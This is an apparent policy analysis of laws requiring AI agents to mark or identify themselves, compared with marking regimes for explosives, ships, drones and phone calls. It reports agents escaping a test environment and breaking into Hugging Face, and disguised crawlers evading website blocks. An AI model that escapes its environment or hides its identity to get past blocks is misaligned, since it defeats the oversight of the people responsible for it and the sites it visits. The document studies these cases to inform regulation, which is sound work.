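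If the aim is to trace attacks, the operator is probably the best party to bind, because it controls the signing key and often knows the customer. The law could also require developers to make their software sign requests by default, so that small operators would not have to build a signing system themselves.

### What triggers the duty

S9934 requires a crawler to disclose its identity and purpose when it visits a news source. An operator whose crawler fails to do so violates S9934 only if they also use the crawler in a way that "would damage, impair or burden" the news source's operation or cause economic harm. An unmarked crawler that fetched one article a day would probably be lawful.

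The effect of the harm condition depends on what "economic harm" means. The bill's sponsor, Senator Michael Gianaris, wrote in a memo quoted by Bloomberg Government that stealth crawlers divert readers away from publishers' websites. On that view, even a crawler that puts no strain on a site could cause economic harm by supplying the site's articles to a chatbot. Martinez and colleagues note that the bill gives no guidance on how the attorney general should decide. The bill also doesn't require the attorney general to prove that anyone was actually injured, which is hard to reconcile with a prohibition that depends on harm.

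A duty to mark agents only when they are likely to cause harm is hard to apply, because the operator has to add the mark before the agent sends its first request but may learn only afterwards that the requests have slowed down a website. Cautious operators will mark everything, while others will leave the mark off and argue later that no harm was likely. A simpler rule would require a mark for certain actions, such as making a payment, opening an account or sending more than a set number of requests an hour.

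H.R. 9915 has a similar harm condition, but adds a prohibition that doesn't depend on harm. Nobody may intentionally hide a bot's nature so that it appears to be a human user, if the bot is used with a generative AI model or service. This could cover products like the six in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that presented themselves like the Chrome browser. The enforcer would have to prove intent, which would be easier if the company advertises its product as human-like.

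Both bills define the software they cover broadly. S9934's "crawler" and H.R. 9915's "bot" include any software that accesses a website, with examples including "client" and "user agent", which are ordinary technical terms for a web browser. Read literally, the definitions cover Firefox when a person uses it to read the news, since it tells the site its name and version but not the reader's purpose. A court would probably reject that reading, but the drafters could avoid the question by excluding software that a person operates directly, page by page.

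A narrow definition, by contrast, can be easy to evade. The Chinese Opinions define agents as systems capable of autonomous "perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". If a binding rule used this definition and required all five abilities, a developer could remove an agent's memory and argue that the rule no longer applied. The American definitions avoid any argument about how autonomous a program has to be.

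### Whether Article 50 covers an agent's actions

Article 50(2) applies to systems that generate synthetic content and requires a mark on their "outputs". An agent's emails and posts are clearly outputs, but the article does not say whether its clicks, purchases and requests to other services are too. Chan argues that they probably are, for three reasons:

- The Act's definition of an AI system lists "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" among its examples of outputs. Buying something online is such a decision, since it changes a bank balance and sends a parcel on its way.
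- The list begins with "such as", so it is not complete. The same definition describes a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and an agent infers its actions from the user's instructions.
- Many actions take the form of text. A request to a weather service, for example, is a few lines of structured text, and Article 50(2) covers synthetic text.

Chan adds that marking agents' actions would serve the article's purpose. If agents like and share political posts, people may mistake the activity for genuine public opinion, just as they may mistake a synthetic video for a real one.

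The argument is stronger for some actions than for others. A request to a web service is text that the system generated, so it fits the wording fairly well. A mouse click fits less well, because a mark must show that an output is "artificially generated or manipulated", and that phrase suits a picture or a piece of writing better than a click. The broad reading also covers too much. Chan accepts that it would include the probabilities a model calculates for each next token, which most users never see, and answers that marking those would be pointless. A court could respond that the article was written for content and that lawmakers should extend it if they want it to cover actions.

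The Code of Practice could resolve much of this uncertainty in practice. Chan drafted wording for it that lists outgoing web requests and "any actions taken in a web browser" among the outputs that signatories must mark. If the code includes similar wording, signatories will have to mark their agents' actions. If it covers only media and ordinary text, a signatory can leave its agents' clicks and payments unmarked and still cite the code as evidence of compliance.

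Article 50(1) separately requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty covers an agent that phones a restaurant to book a table, but not one that sends the booking to the restaurant's server, because no person receives it.

### What the agent must disclose

At a minimum, a law can require a statement that an agent is at work. Chan shows that this could be as simple as adding the line "AI_generated: True" to a web request. Anyone could delete the line or add it to a human-written message. Article 50(2) therefore also requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as is technically feasible and taking account of cost.

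Chan infers from this that recipients must be able to check who created a mark and whether anyone has changed it. Otherwise an attacker could discredit a message a person wrote by labeling it as AI-generated. Digital signatures make both checks possible, and Web Bot Auth already uses them for web requests, so a provider could hardly argue that they are infeasible. But the article doesn't mention signatures, and Chan's inference is one researcher's interpretation of four adjectives.

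Watermarks would be a poor way to meet the requirement. Chan notes that requests to web services are often short and must follow an exact format, which leaves little room to hide a pattern. Current watermarks also hold too little data for a digital signature. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, and AgentMark embedded about five bits per task, so an agent would need more than 100 tasks to embed one signature. Chan suggests that a watermark could instead point to a signature stored on a website.

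The American bills on stealth crawlers require crawlers to disclose more information, but with weaker evidence that it is true. S9934 requires a "valid and accurate" user-agent string containing the product, its version and the company behind it, but an attacker can copy another agent's string. The bill would punish the attacker if the attorney general found them, while a signature would let a newspaper detect the copied string at once.

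H.R. 9915 would require the same kind of string. It doesn't authorise the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to issue regulations, so the FTC couldn't use the bill to require signatures later. A better law would require a verifiable mark and let an agency name the accepted formats, so that the law doesn't have to change with each new protocol. Warner's bill does something like this. Davis Wright Tremaine expl​ains that NIST would identify open protocols for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions, and would develop standards where none exist.

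S9934 also requires the string to identify the wrong party for tracing an attack. The string must name the company behind the software, which may not be the operator. A rule meant to support investigations should require the operator's identity, or an identifier that a registry can link to the operator.

Both bills also require an agent to disclose its purpose, which may be the hardest part to comply with. S9934 requires disclosure of "all uses and purposes" that a news source's content *could* serve. An operator could never complete such a list, because an article can end up in a summary, a translation, a training set or a lawsuit. H.R. 9915 refers to proposed uses, which an operator can at least know. Martinez and colleagues doubt that a user-agent string has room for everything S9934 requires. But the bill allows operators to state the purpose elsewhere, in any format the publisher can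 access, so a link to a web page might be enough. A short list of standard categories, such as search, training, and acting for a user, would be easier for both sides to use.

Warner's bill is concerned more with permission than with purpose. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), agents would have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. Descriptions of the registry vary. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes a list of software providers that people can use to establish human ownership of agents, whereas DLA Piper write that the registry would also track "designations", or users' choices of an agent to represent them. A federal record of who uses which agent would be far more sensitive than a list of companies, so the committee should specify which of these the FTC may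 keep.

China's proposed platform would hold information on developers, deployment methods, interface protocols and compliance certificates. The passage of the Opinions describing the platform does not mention users, though digital identity management could later include them. The Opinions also propose "verifiable and traceable mechanisms", possibly using blockchain, for agents' behaviour in important settings.

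The Stop Rogue AI Act would have organisations keep records, but not necessarily show them to anyone outside. Its standards would call for a continuous, machine-readable inventory of an organisation's agents and tamper-proof logs of their actions. Gottheimer told Sabin that the bill would help companies identify the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". An inventory can do this only for agents the company has recorded, so it will not cover an intruder's agent, although the missing entry may alert the security team.

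Opponents of compulsory disclosure say it takes away a legitimate form of anonymity. In *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web*, Noble (2026) describes these crawlers as simply automated tools for collecting public data, and argues that the bills are the greater threat. Noble works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that joined other organisations in asking Hochul to reject S9934. They argue in their letter that the bill "harms free expression" (Alajaji and Noble, 2026, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul*).

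The objection is strongest when a website is being investigated. A researcher testing whether a news site shows different prices or stories to different readers may get a false result if the site can identify the researcher. A drafter could let such researchers use a pseudonym that a court can trace, or exempt small-scale research, but S9934 does neither.

### Who checks

A regulator can test an agent before anyone complains. For Article 50, Chan suggests that a government body could test AI systems to see whether they mark their actions. An inspector could install the agent, send it to a test website and check whether its requests carry the mark. This would catch a developer that never added the mark, but not a user who removes it from their own copy. The inspector would also need a trusted list of providers' public keys, and Chan leaves open who should vouch for them.

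Warner's bill would use a register and private certifiers. According to Biometric Update, the discussion draft let the FTC accept registrations based on the provider's own statements. The FTC or an independent certification body would then evaluate each one within 180 days. A provider in good standing with a certifier would be presumed to comply unless the FTC proved otherwise.

If registered agents get access before the evaluation, 180 days is a long time to rely on a provider's unverified claims. Fox Tempest signed malware with certificates that lasted only 72 hours. A provisional registration could set low limits on payments and the number of users until someone has checked the provider. In the meantime, platforms could offer some protection by refusing agents on security grounds, though they would have to report each refusal to the FTC.

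The stealth-crawler bills involve no advance inspection, so enforcement depends on a website noticing unusual traffic, working out that it comes from an unmarked agent and persuading an official to act. In New York, only the attorney general could sue. H.R. 9915 would let both the FTC and the states sue, and the states could also seek damages for their residents. They would have six years from the violation to sue, although a website may delete the relevant logs much sooner.

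The Chinese Opinions call for stricter checks on riskier uses. In sensitive sectors, cyberspace officials and the sector's regulator are to decide where agents may operate and to use filing requirements, testing and recalls, as existing law permits. For entertainment and office work, the document relies on self-assessment, reporting and supervision by platforms. A company that sells a medical agent in China will therefore probably face a registration duty under health regulation before any general register exists.

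### What the penalty is

The fine for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum is €60 million.

The American amounts look smaller but depend heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose a crawler visits one newspaper 100 times a day for 30 days. If all the visits together count as one violation, the maximum under S9934 is $15,000 × 30 = $450,000. If each visit is a violation, the maximum is $45 million. Martinez and colleagues identify how to count violations as one of the bill's main uncertainties. Under H.R. 9915 the range is wider, from $53,000 for one violation to $159 million for 3,000. Because an agent can send thousands of requests in minutes, a drafter should define what counts as one violation, for example each day that an operator runs an unmarked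 agent against one website.

A fine also deters only people who expect to pay it. If staying unmarked brings an operator a gain *G*, and the chance of being identified and fined is *q*, the fine *F* outweighs the gain on average only if

*F* > *G* / *q*.

A fine above $200,000 would deter a well-known company that makes $100,000 by hiding its agents and has a 50% chance of being fined. For an anonymous operator that makes the same amount but has a 1% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $10 million, which the operator may be unable to pay. Making operators easier to identify would therefore deter them much more than raising the fine.

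Under Warner's bill, the FTC could seek civil penalties, possibly for each affected user, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The FTC could also remove a provider from the registry, and the provider's agents would then lose their guaranteed access to the large platforms. This sanction does not depend on collecting money. The Stop Rogue AI Act relies on a similar incentive. Its standards are voluntary for most organisations, but Sabin reports that the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

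None of these schemes seems to penalize forging another party's mark more heavily than omitting a mark. They probably should, because a forged mark sends investigators to an innocent company, while a missing one only leaves them without a lead. An honest operator whose signatures fail because of an expired key has neither forged nor omitted a mark. A short period to fix such faults would keep small operators from leaving marks off for fear of getting them wrong.

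### Reaching the code, the conduct and the operator

Article 50 comes closest to regulating an agent's code, because the provider has to build marking into the system before releasing it. But the required marks go on the system's output, so a developer can comply without signing the program file. China's testing and recall measures and the security standards behind Warner's registry could also apply to the product itself. S9934 and H.R. 9915 regulate only what the software does when it visits a website. Someone could publish the code of an unmarked agent in New York without breaking S9934, as long as they did not run it against a news source in a harmful way.

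The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not from Article 50. A group that releases an open-source agent in Europe must therefore include the mark, but it still complies if a user later removes the mark.

Several of the texts can apply to foreign operators, but enforcing them abroad can be difficult. The AI Act covers providers outside the EU that put systems on the EU market, and some whose systems produce output used there. S9934 protects any news source with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York, wherever the publisher is based, and sets no condition on where the operator is. A foreign company with American or European customers has revenue to lose and will probably comply. An operator can ignore a judgment from a country where it has no assets, staff or customers, unless its own government helps to enforce it.

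Only S9934 includes a special procedure for identifying anonymous operators. Before filing a lawsuit, a publisher may ask a court clerk for a subpoena that orders an internet provider to identify an alleged violator. The clerk "shall" issue it within a reasonable time, and a judge handles the request only where there is no clerk. Martinez and colleagues see some inherent judicial oversight in this process, but the wording leaves little room for a clerk to refuse. They also note that the bill doesn't restrict what the publisher may do with the name. A publisher could use the procedure to unmask a critic who had been collecting its articles. Requiring a judge to examine the evidence and letting the person object would reduce that risk.

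The subpoena works only if the internet provider knows who is running the crawler and has to obey. It could identify a New York company that crawls from its own office. It would achieve little against someone who connects through a foreign VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address, if the VPN keeps no records. If someone crawls through a hacked home router, the subpoena would lead the publisher to the router's owner instead.

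Suppose a fraudster abroad uses a modified open-weight model to run the earlier example's agent, which buys concert tickets with stolen card numbers. S9934 doesn't apply, because a ticket shop is not a news source. The developer may have complied with Article 50 before the fraudster removed the mark. Existing fraud laws already prohibit what the agent does. H.R. 9915 probably would too, but the FTC would have to find the fraudster to enforce it. If the shop is large enough for Warner's bill to cover it, its interface for registered agents could reject this one. The fraudster would then have the agent use the shop's ordinary web page, where it would look like any other customer.

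## How earlier marking rules fared against those who ignored them

Governments have already required marks on plastic explosives, ships, drones and telephone calls. Code signing, by contrast, spread mainly because operating systems warn about unsigned programs. Some people have left off, faked or found a way around each of the four required marks.

### Plastic explosives

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Plastic explosive gives off very little vapour, so it is hard to detect in luggage. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, responded with a resolution urging its member states to act, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (2010). The states concluded a convention on marking plastic explosives in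 Montreal on 1 March 1991, and it took effect on 21 June 1998.

Explosives manufacturers must add a chemical that commercial detectors and sniffer dogs can find. Member states must also ban making or moving unmarked explosives and strictly control who holds them, according to LegaCarta, a database of trade treaties. The chemical only makes a hidden bomb easier to find and doesn't identify the buyer, so it does much less than most proposals expect from a mark on agents.

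Member states can amend the annex that lists the approved chemicals without negotiating a new treaty, and an amendment binds every member that doesn't expressly object. ICAO records that one chemical came off the list in March 2002, and that the minimum concentration of another, DMNB, rose from 0.1% to 1% by mass in December 2005. A law on agents needs a similar way to update its signature formats.

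Cyprus's implementing law, published by CyLaw, lets customs officers check a seller's claim that an explosive contains the chemical. They can demand a certificate from the manufacturer, test the explosive themselves, or do both.

The Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives had 143 parties in April 2010 and 155 by October 2018, according to the encyclopedia entry of that name. These numbers count governments that accepted the duty to mark explosives. There seems to be no public figure for how much plastic explosive contains the marking chemical, or how often police find some that doesn't. The rule probably works well for licensed factories, which are few and easy to inspect, but nobody appears to have measured this.

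Old stocks delayed the convention's effect, because it gave states three years to dispose of most unmarked civilian stocks and fifteen years for most military ones. Bombers can also use explosives that the convention doesn't cover. The men who attacked London's transport system in 2005 made their explosives from hydrogen peroxide, though probably not because of the marking rule.

### Ships' transponders

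Large ships carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position and course to nearby vessels and the authorities. International rules require one on passenger ships and on other ships of at least 300 gross tonnage that make international voyages. Governments set their own rules for most fishing boats. AIS broadcasts carry no digital signature, so a crew can send false data as easily as it can switch the transponder off.

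A ship's hull shows up on radar whether or not its transponder is on, so researchers can count the vessels that don't broadcast. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024) compared satellite images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 with the positions vessels broadcast. Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, as was 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity.

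Many of the missing vessels broke no rule. Faunalytics' *Most Fishing Vessels Operate Hidden From Public Knowledge* explains that some vessels don't have to use AIS, that satellite reception is poor in places, and that some governments restrict the signals their coastal stations receive. The satellite figures therefore don't measure how many vessels disobeyed, but they show how misleading a count of only marked vessels can be. Public tracking data suggested similar amounts of fishing in Asia and Europe, while satellite images showed seven times as many fishing vessels in Asia, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Mapping Human Activity at Sea From Space*.

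Tankers that carry Russian oil despite Western sanctions use more elaborate tricks. In a "handshake", a tanker passes close to a fishing vessel and the two swap AIS identities, so that the authorities mistake the tanker for the fishing vessel. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026) describes such swaps off the British Isles. On 27 August 2026 another tanker, the Pirop, broadcast from two places about 800 kilometres apart. Analysts cited in FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) think such ships are now hiding from Ukrainian drones as well as from sanctions enforcement.

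Stopping one of these tankers can take military force. In June 2026 British commandos boarded the Smyrtos from helicopters as it carried more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil through the English Channel, in an operation that took six hours. The fleet has more than 700 ships and carries 75% of Russia's sanctioned oil, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Defies Sanctions* (2026).

The Smyrtos was flying the flag of Cameroon, and the British authorities are trying to prove that it had no right to. After the ship was seized, owners largely gave up false flags. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026) reports that the maritime company Windward found no falsely flagged tanker had loaded Russian oil in the two months to early September. Many owners moved their ships to Russia's own register instead. It took in 86 ships from the beginning of July to early October,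 according to Lloyd's List Intelligence figures in FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026).

A navy has a legal right to board a ship without a nationality, but boarding one registered in Russia could start a confrontation with Russia. The owners who replaced their false flags with real Russian ones are therefore better protected than before, and they can still carry the oil.

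### Remote ID for drones

In January 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and location through a "digital license plate" called Remote ID. Anyone nearby with a phone or other suitable receiver can pick up the signal over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Operators can buy a drone with Remote ID built in, attach a separate broadcast module, or fly only in designated areas where drones don't need it. Recreational drones weighing 0.55 pounds or less are generally exempt. Operators who break the rule face fines or the suspension of their license, according to Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*.

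A drone's Remote ID broadcast doesn't give the owner's name, so police have to get it from the FAA's registration database, which is not public. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024) that the FAA had no timeline for an interface that would give police this information. The Department of Homeland Security was developing an app that depended on the interface, and the app had no timeline either.

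More than three years after the FAA issued its Remote ID rule, many police officers couldn't readily use the identifiers that drones were broadcasting. The local, state and tribal police agencies that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. GAO's 23 interviews with police and industry groups can't represent the whole country, but the missing Remote ID interface affected every police force.

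There seems to be no official national figure for compliance. Rupprecht Law, a law firm, counted 4,612 registered drones from four manufacturers that appeared not to comply, about 62% of the roughly 7,500 it examined. That sample is too small and selective to represent American drones in general, since the FAA put the commercial fleet alone at about 727,000 at the end of 2022. The firm suspects that many operators don't know about the rule.

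Manufacturers also make mistakes. SkySafe, a company that tracks drones, found that 43% of the Parrot drones broadcasting Remote ID over a 30-day period sent identifiers in the wrong format. An enforcer who treated every faulty mark as evasion would accuse many owners who had not altered their drones.

Remote ID receivers can't detect drones that don't broadcast Remote ID. ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drones for the FAA, used data from these receivers and found flights above the 400-foot limit and near airfields. These operators broke flight rules while their drones were broadcasting an identity. Most flights were so short that they left little time to intervene. Finding an operator who has switched Remote ID off requires another method, such as radar or a sensor that picks up the drone's control signals.

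### Signed telephone calls

The closest precedent for signing agents' requests is STIR/SHAKEN, the American system for signing telephone calls. It is meant to stop scammers from displaying a false number, such as a bank's. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the Federal Communications Commission, describes how it works:

1. The caller's phone company decides how much it can vouch for. Level A means that it knows the customer and has verified their right to use the number. Level B means that it knows the customer but hasn't verified the number. Level C usually means that it is passing on a call from elsewhere and doesn't know the caller.
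2. It signs a short record containing the number and the level, and sends this with the call, along with the address of its public key.
3. The recipient's phone company fetches the key and checks the signature. It can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

These grades, which the industry calls "attestation levels", record only what a phone company claims to know. They are unrelated to hardware attestation.

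The duty covers phone companies wherever their networks use internet technology. More than 1,900 companies take part, according to STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the system. They pay between $450 and $97,500 a year. Before a company can sign calls, an administrator checks it against several FCC databases. During the long government shutdown in 2025 those databases were offline or out of date, so new companies couldn't join. A compulsory register of agents would need a way to keep admitting newcomers during such an outage.

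TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, found that 54.8% of the calls its customers received in August 2026 arrived with a signature, the highest share yet (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). The share had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, which TransNexus blamed partly on signed calls passing through older networks, which can't carry the signature. Traffic between the top American carriers was signed more often, with 84% carrying a verified signature in the first half of 2025 (TNS, 2025).

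Industry groups told the FCC that some scammers deliberately route calls through the older networks to remove the signature and reduce the chance of being blocked. Others find a phone company that will sign their calls. In 2024 Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 calls at level A that used a false number and an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had accepted its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

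Many illegal calls are signed. Originating phone companies had signed about 65% of the suspicious calls that investigators traced to their source, according to ZipDX, a phone company cited by the FCC. Numeracle, which sells caller-verification services, estimates that 48% of illegal calls carry a level A signature.

The figures from TransNexus suggest a lower share for robocalls. In August 2026 robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls but only 1.6% of A-level calls, and 33.8% of all calls had level A. The share of robocalls with level A was therefore about

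0.338 × 1.6 / 3.2 = 17%.

The two estimates probably differ because the companies use different data and because not every robocall is illegal. An A-level call is half as likely as an average call to be a robocall, according to TransNexus's figures, so the level can help a spam filter, but it doesn't prove that a call is honest. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed.

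Investigators can also use the signature to identify which phone company to ask about a call, and STI-GA reports that this makes tracing faster. A few companies seem to cause most of the harm. In ZipDX's analysis, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls. It is difficult to get other phone companies to stop taking these carriers' traffic, because they earn money from carrying it.

Regulators can cut off a phone company. Phone companies may accept calls only from companies listed in an FCC database, and in October 2026 the FCC ordered them to block all calls from Digital Solutions. *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations* (Keith, 2026) reports that the company had failed to deal with suspected illegal calls or correct its FCC certification. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom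 companies from direct access to American phone numbers.

Removal from the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database doesn't always keep a company out. In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 entries. STI-GA found only 52 that might belong to companies with the right to sign calls, and seven companies faced losing that right by the end of 2025. Some had a second entry under another name, and others quickly registered again. In 2025, 99 companies lost the right to sign because they hadn't paid their fees.

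In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over internet connections, except emergency calls. The proposal does not cover calls arriving from older networks, and the FCC asked whether dishonest companies would respond by moving to those networks. Blocking every unsigned call would prevent this, but at August 2026 signing rates it would also stop about 45% of all calls, most of them presumably legitimate.

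### Few producers

The figures for the four rules measure different things, so they can't support a strict ranking:

| Rule | Who applies the mark | Best available figure | What happens without a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic explosives | Manufacturer | 155 states had ratified by October 2018 | States must prohibit manufacture and trade |
| Ship transponders | Shipowner and crew | 24–28% of industrial fishing vessels publicly tracked, though many need not broadcast | Most ships keep sailing, and navies board a few |
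| Drone Remote ID | Manufacturer or operator | No national rate | A fine or suspension, if the authorities find the operator |
| Signed calls | Phone company | 54.8% of calls arrive signed | The call usually goes through, though filters may block it |

Marking rules work better when a few companies can apply the mark for everyone else. An explosives factory marks whole batches, so its customers don't have to do anything. Drone owners have more to do under Remote ID if their drones don't have it built in, and Rupprecht Law found that very few of them had added a broadcast module.

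AI agents meet this condition only in part. A handful of companies run the most capable closed models and many of the platforms that host agents, and they could sign for their users. But an open-weight model can be used indefinitely, and anyone who has it can pass on copies. Unmarked plastic explosive has to come from a supplier or a factory, and each bomb uses some of it up. A deadline for disposing of old stocks, like the one for explosives, would therefore achieve little against open-weight models.

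### A point that can refuse the unmarked

Marks are also more effective when those without them have to get past someone who can turn them away. Exporters of explosives have to go through customs. Robocallers need phone companies to carry their calls, so blocking one company can stop all of its customers at once. Drones, by contrast, can take off from any field, and ships face no checkpoint on most of the sea, though the English Channel gave the British navy a place to intercept the Smyrtos.

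Agents pass through points where their signatures could be checked, including websites, payment services and companies like Cloudflare. But older telephone networks give callers a way around marking rules, and a shop's ordinary web page gives agents a similar way around a signature check on its API. Requiring signatures on the page too would turn away many honest customers, unless the shop can tell people from agents. The companies that control these points may also have little reason to be strict. A cloud host that charges for computing time earns money from a fraudster's agents, much as a phone company does from robocalls.

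### An independent view of the unmarked

Satellites let researchers count ships that don't broadcast, and a chemical test can show that an explosive lacks the marking agent. But Remote ID receivers alone can't detect a drone that doesn't broadcast.

Agents are more like the drones in this respect, because an agent in an ordinary browser can pass for a person. Fingerprinting can identify some agents, but it can't detect all of them the way a radar image shows every hull. Without a count of all agents, a government can't calculate what share of them comply. If 90% of the agents that a website recognises are signed, that figure excludes every agent the website mistook for a person.

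A regulator could get a partial estimate by setting up test websites that people have no reason to visit and counting how many automated visitors sign their requests. This would mostly measure crawlers that move from site to site, and would miss an agent sent to attack one bank.

### A benefit to whoever carries the mark

AIS helps ships avoid collisions, so most captains have a reason to leave it on even when nobody is checking. A legitimate business benefits from signing its calls if that makes them less likely to look like spam. Remote ID offers drone operators less. Commercial operators told GAO that the system's short-range broadcasts can't supply the real-time network data they need for more advanced flights.

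The benefit of carrying a mark disappears when others use it against the bearer. A sanctioned tanker that broadcasts its true position is easier to seize or attack. Agents face a milder version of this problem. A signature may get an agent past a bot filter, but it also makes it easier for publishers to block the agent or for shops to charge it more. Operators who expect this will prefer their agents to look human. The guaranteed platform access in Senator Warner's bill would help reduce this problem.

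### Nothing to board

Explosives, ships and drones are marked physical objects that someone can seize. A phone call is not a physical object, but it depends on companies to carry it, and investigators can trace it back from one company to the next. An agent's requests can cross several hosts and hacked machines, whose owners may keep no records and may have no duty to help.

Agents can also change identity more easily than ships. Two ships have to meet at sea for a handshake, while an agent can switch to a new key in a fraction of a second. When the British navy seized the Smyrtos, the oil on board stopped moving. Seizing an agent's server may not stop the agent, because the operator can start another copy in a different country within minutes. To stop all the copies, police would usually have to find the operator, which the missing mark was supposed to help them do.

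## Criminals, evaders, hijacked agents and escaped agents

Some companies disguise their agents to get into websites that would otherwise block them. Criminals rent a model from a provider, run one themselves, or take over other people's agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A marking rule would affect each of these cases differently, so a drafter should ask the same three questions about each.

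| Who is behind the agent | Would it carry a mark? | Would the mark survive? | Would it help anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm hiding its agent for profit | Yes, if the law required one and the firm feared the penalty | Usually | Websites could recognise the agent and refuse it |
| A criminal renting a hosted model | Not on its requests, but possibly in its choices of action | Perhaps, in a long enough log | It could show which provider to ask |
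| A criminal running an open-weight model | No | There is nothing to survive | No |
| Someone who has hijacked a marked agent | Yes | Yes | It leads to the victim, who can stop the agent |
| Nobody, because the agent has escaped | Only if the operator also marks agents in testing | Not on requests sent through other people's machines | It might have saved up to a week in the Hugging Face case |

### Firms that hide their agents

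Cloudflare customers who had blocked both of Perplexity's declared crawlers complained that the AI search engine could still read their pages, according to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025). To test this, Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to tell all crawlers to stay away, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about the sites, it gave detailed answers about their content.

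Cloudflare found that after a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from software posing as Chrome on a Mac, using internet addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It counted 20–25 million declared requests a day and 3–6 million disguised ones, so 11–23% of the traffic it attributed to Perplexity was disguised. These are Cloudflare's own figures, and it sells protection against such crawlers.

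Cloudflare recognised the disguised crawler from patterns in its traffic, blocked it, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. It ran the same test on ChatGPT, which stopped crawling when robots.txt disallowed it and again when it received a block page. Because OpenAI did not disguise its crawler, it did not get the content that Perplexity obtained. As long as identification is voluntary, a company that hides its crawler can offer its customers better answers than a competitor that doesn't.

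Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns the agent in Comet, which can shop while the user is logged in. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves, for example in the user-agent string, and to stay on the public parts of the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025.

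In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent out of Amazon customers' accounts, but on 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the user's own browser then contacts Amazon. The court therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking law.

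Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the decision covers only the CFAA and a similar Californian law, and that the result might differ for a more autonomous agent or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon has since amended its complaint to accuse Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

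If a marking law required "whoever accesses a website" to identify their agent, a court following this reasoning might apply it to the shopper, who can't change how Comet identifies itself to Amazon. To cover Perplexity, the law would have to name the company that makes or supplies the agent.

A firm like Perplexity would probably comply with such a law, because it has customers, revenue and a reputation to lose. The mark would also survive in most copies of its browser, since few shoppers would modify theirs to remove it. But a simple, truthful label would have been enough for Amazon, which needed to tell the agent's clicks from its customers' own. Amazon didn't need help finding out who was responsible.

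Websites can already require such a label in their terms of service, and the Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to enforce its terms. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the anti-hacking law, but LinkedIn later won on its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. LinkedIn and Amazon can afford years of litigation. A marking law would help small publishers more, if a public authority enforced it for them.

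Firms may still resist, because a mark also makes an agent easier to block. Constantin reports that Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store, about three weeks before Meta began signing some of Muse's requests.

### Criminals who rent a hosted model

In February 2026 researchers discovered that intruders had compromised Mexican government systems and water utilities. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that the intruders combined OpenAI's GPT models with Anthropic's Claude. Both companies run their models on their own or their cloud partners' servers, and would presumably obey a law on marking.

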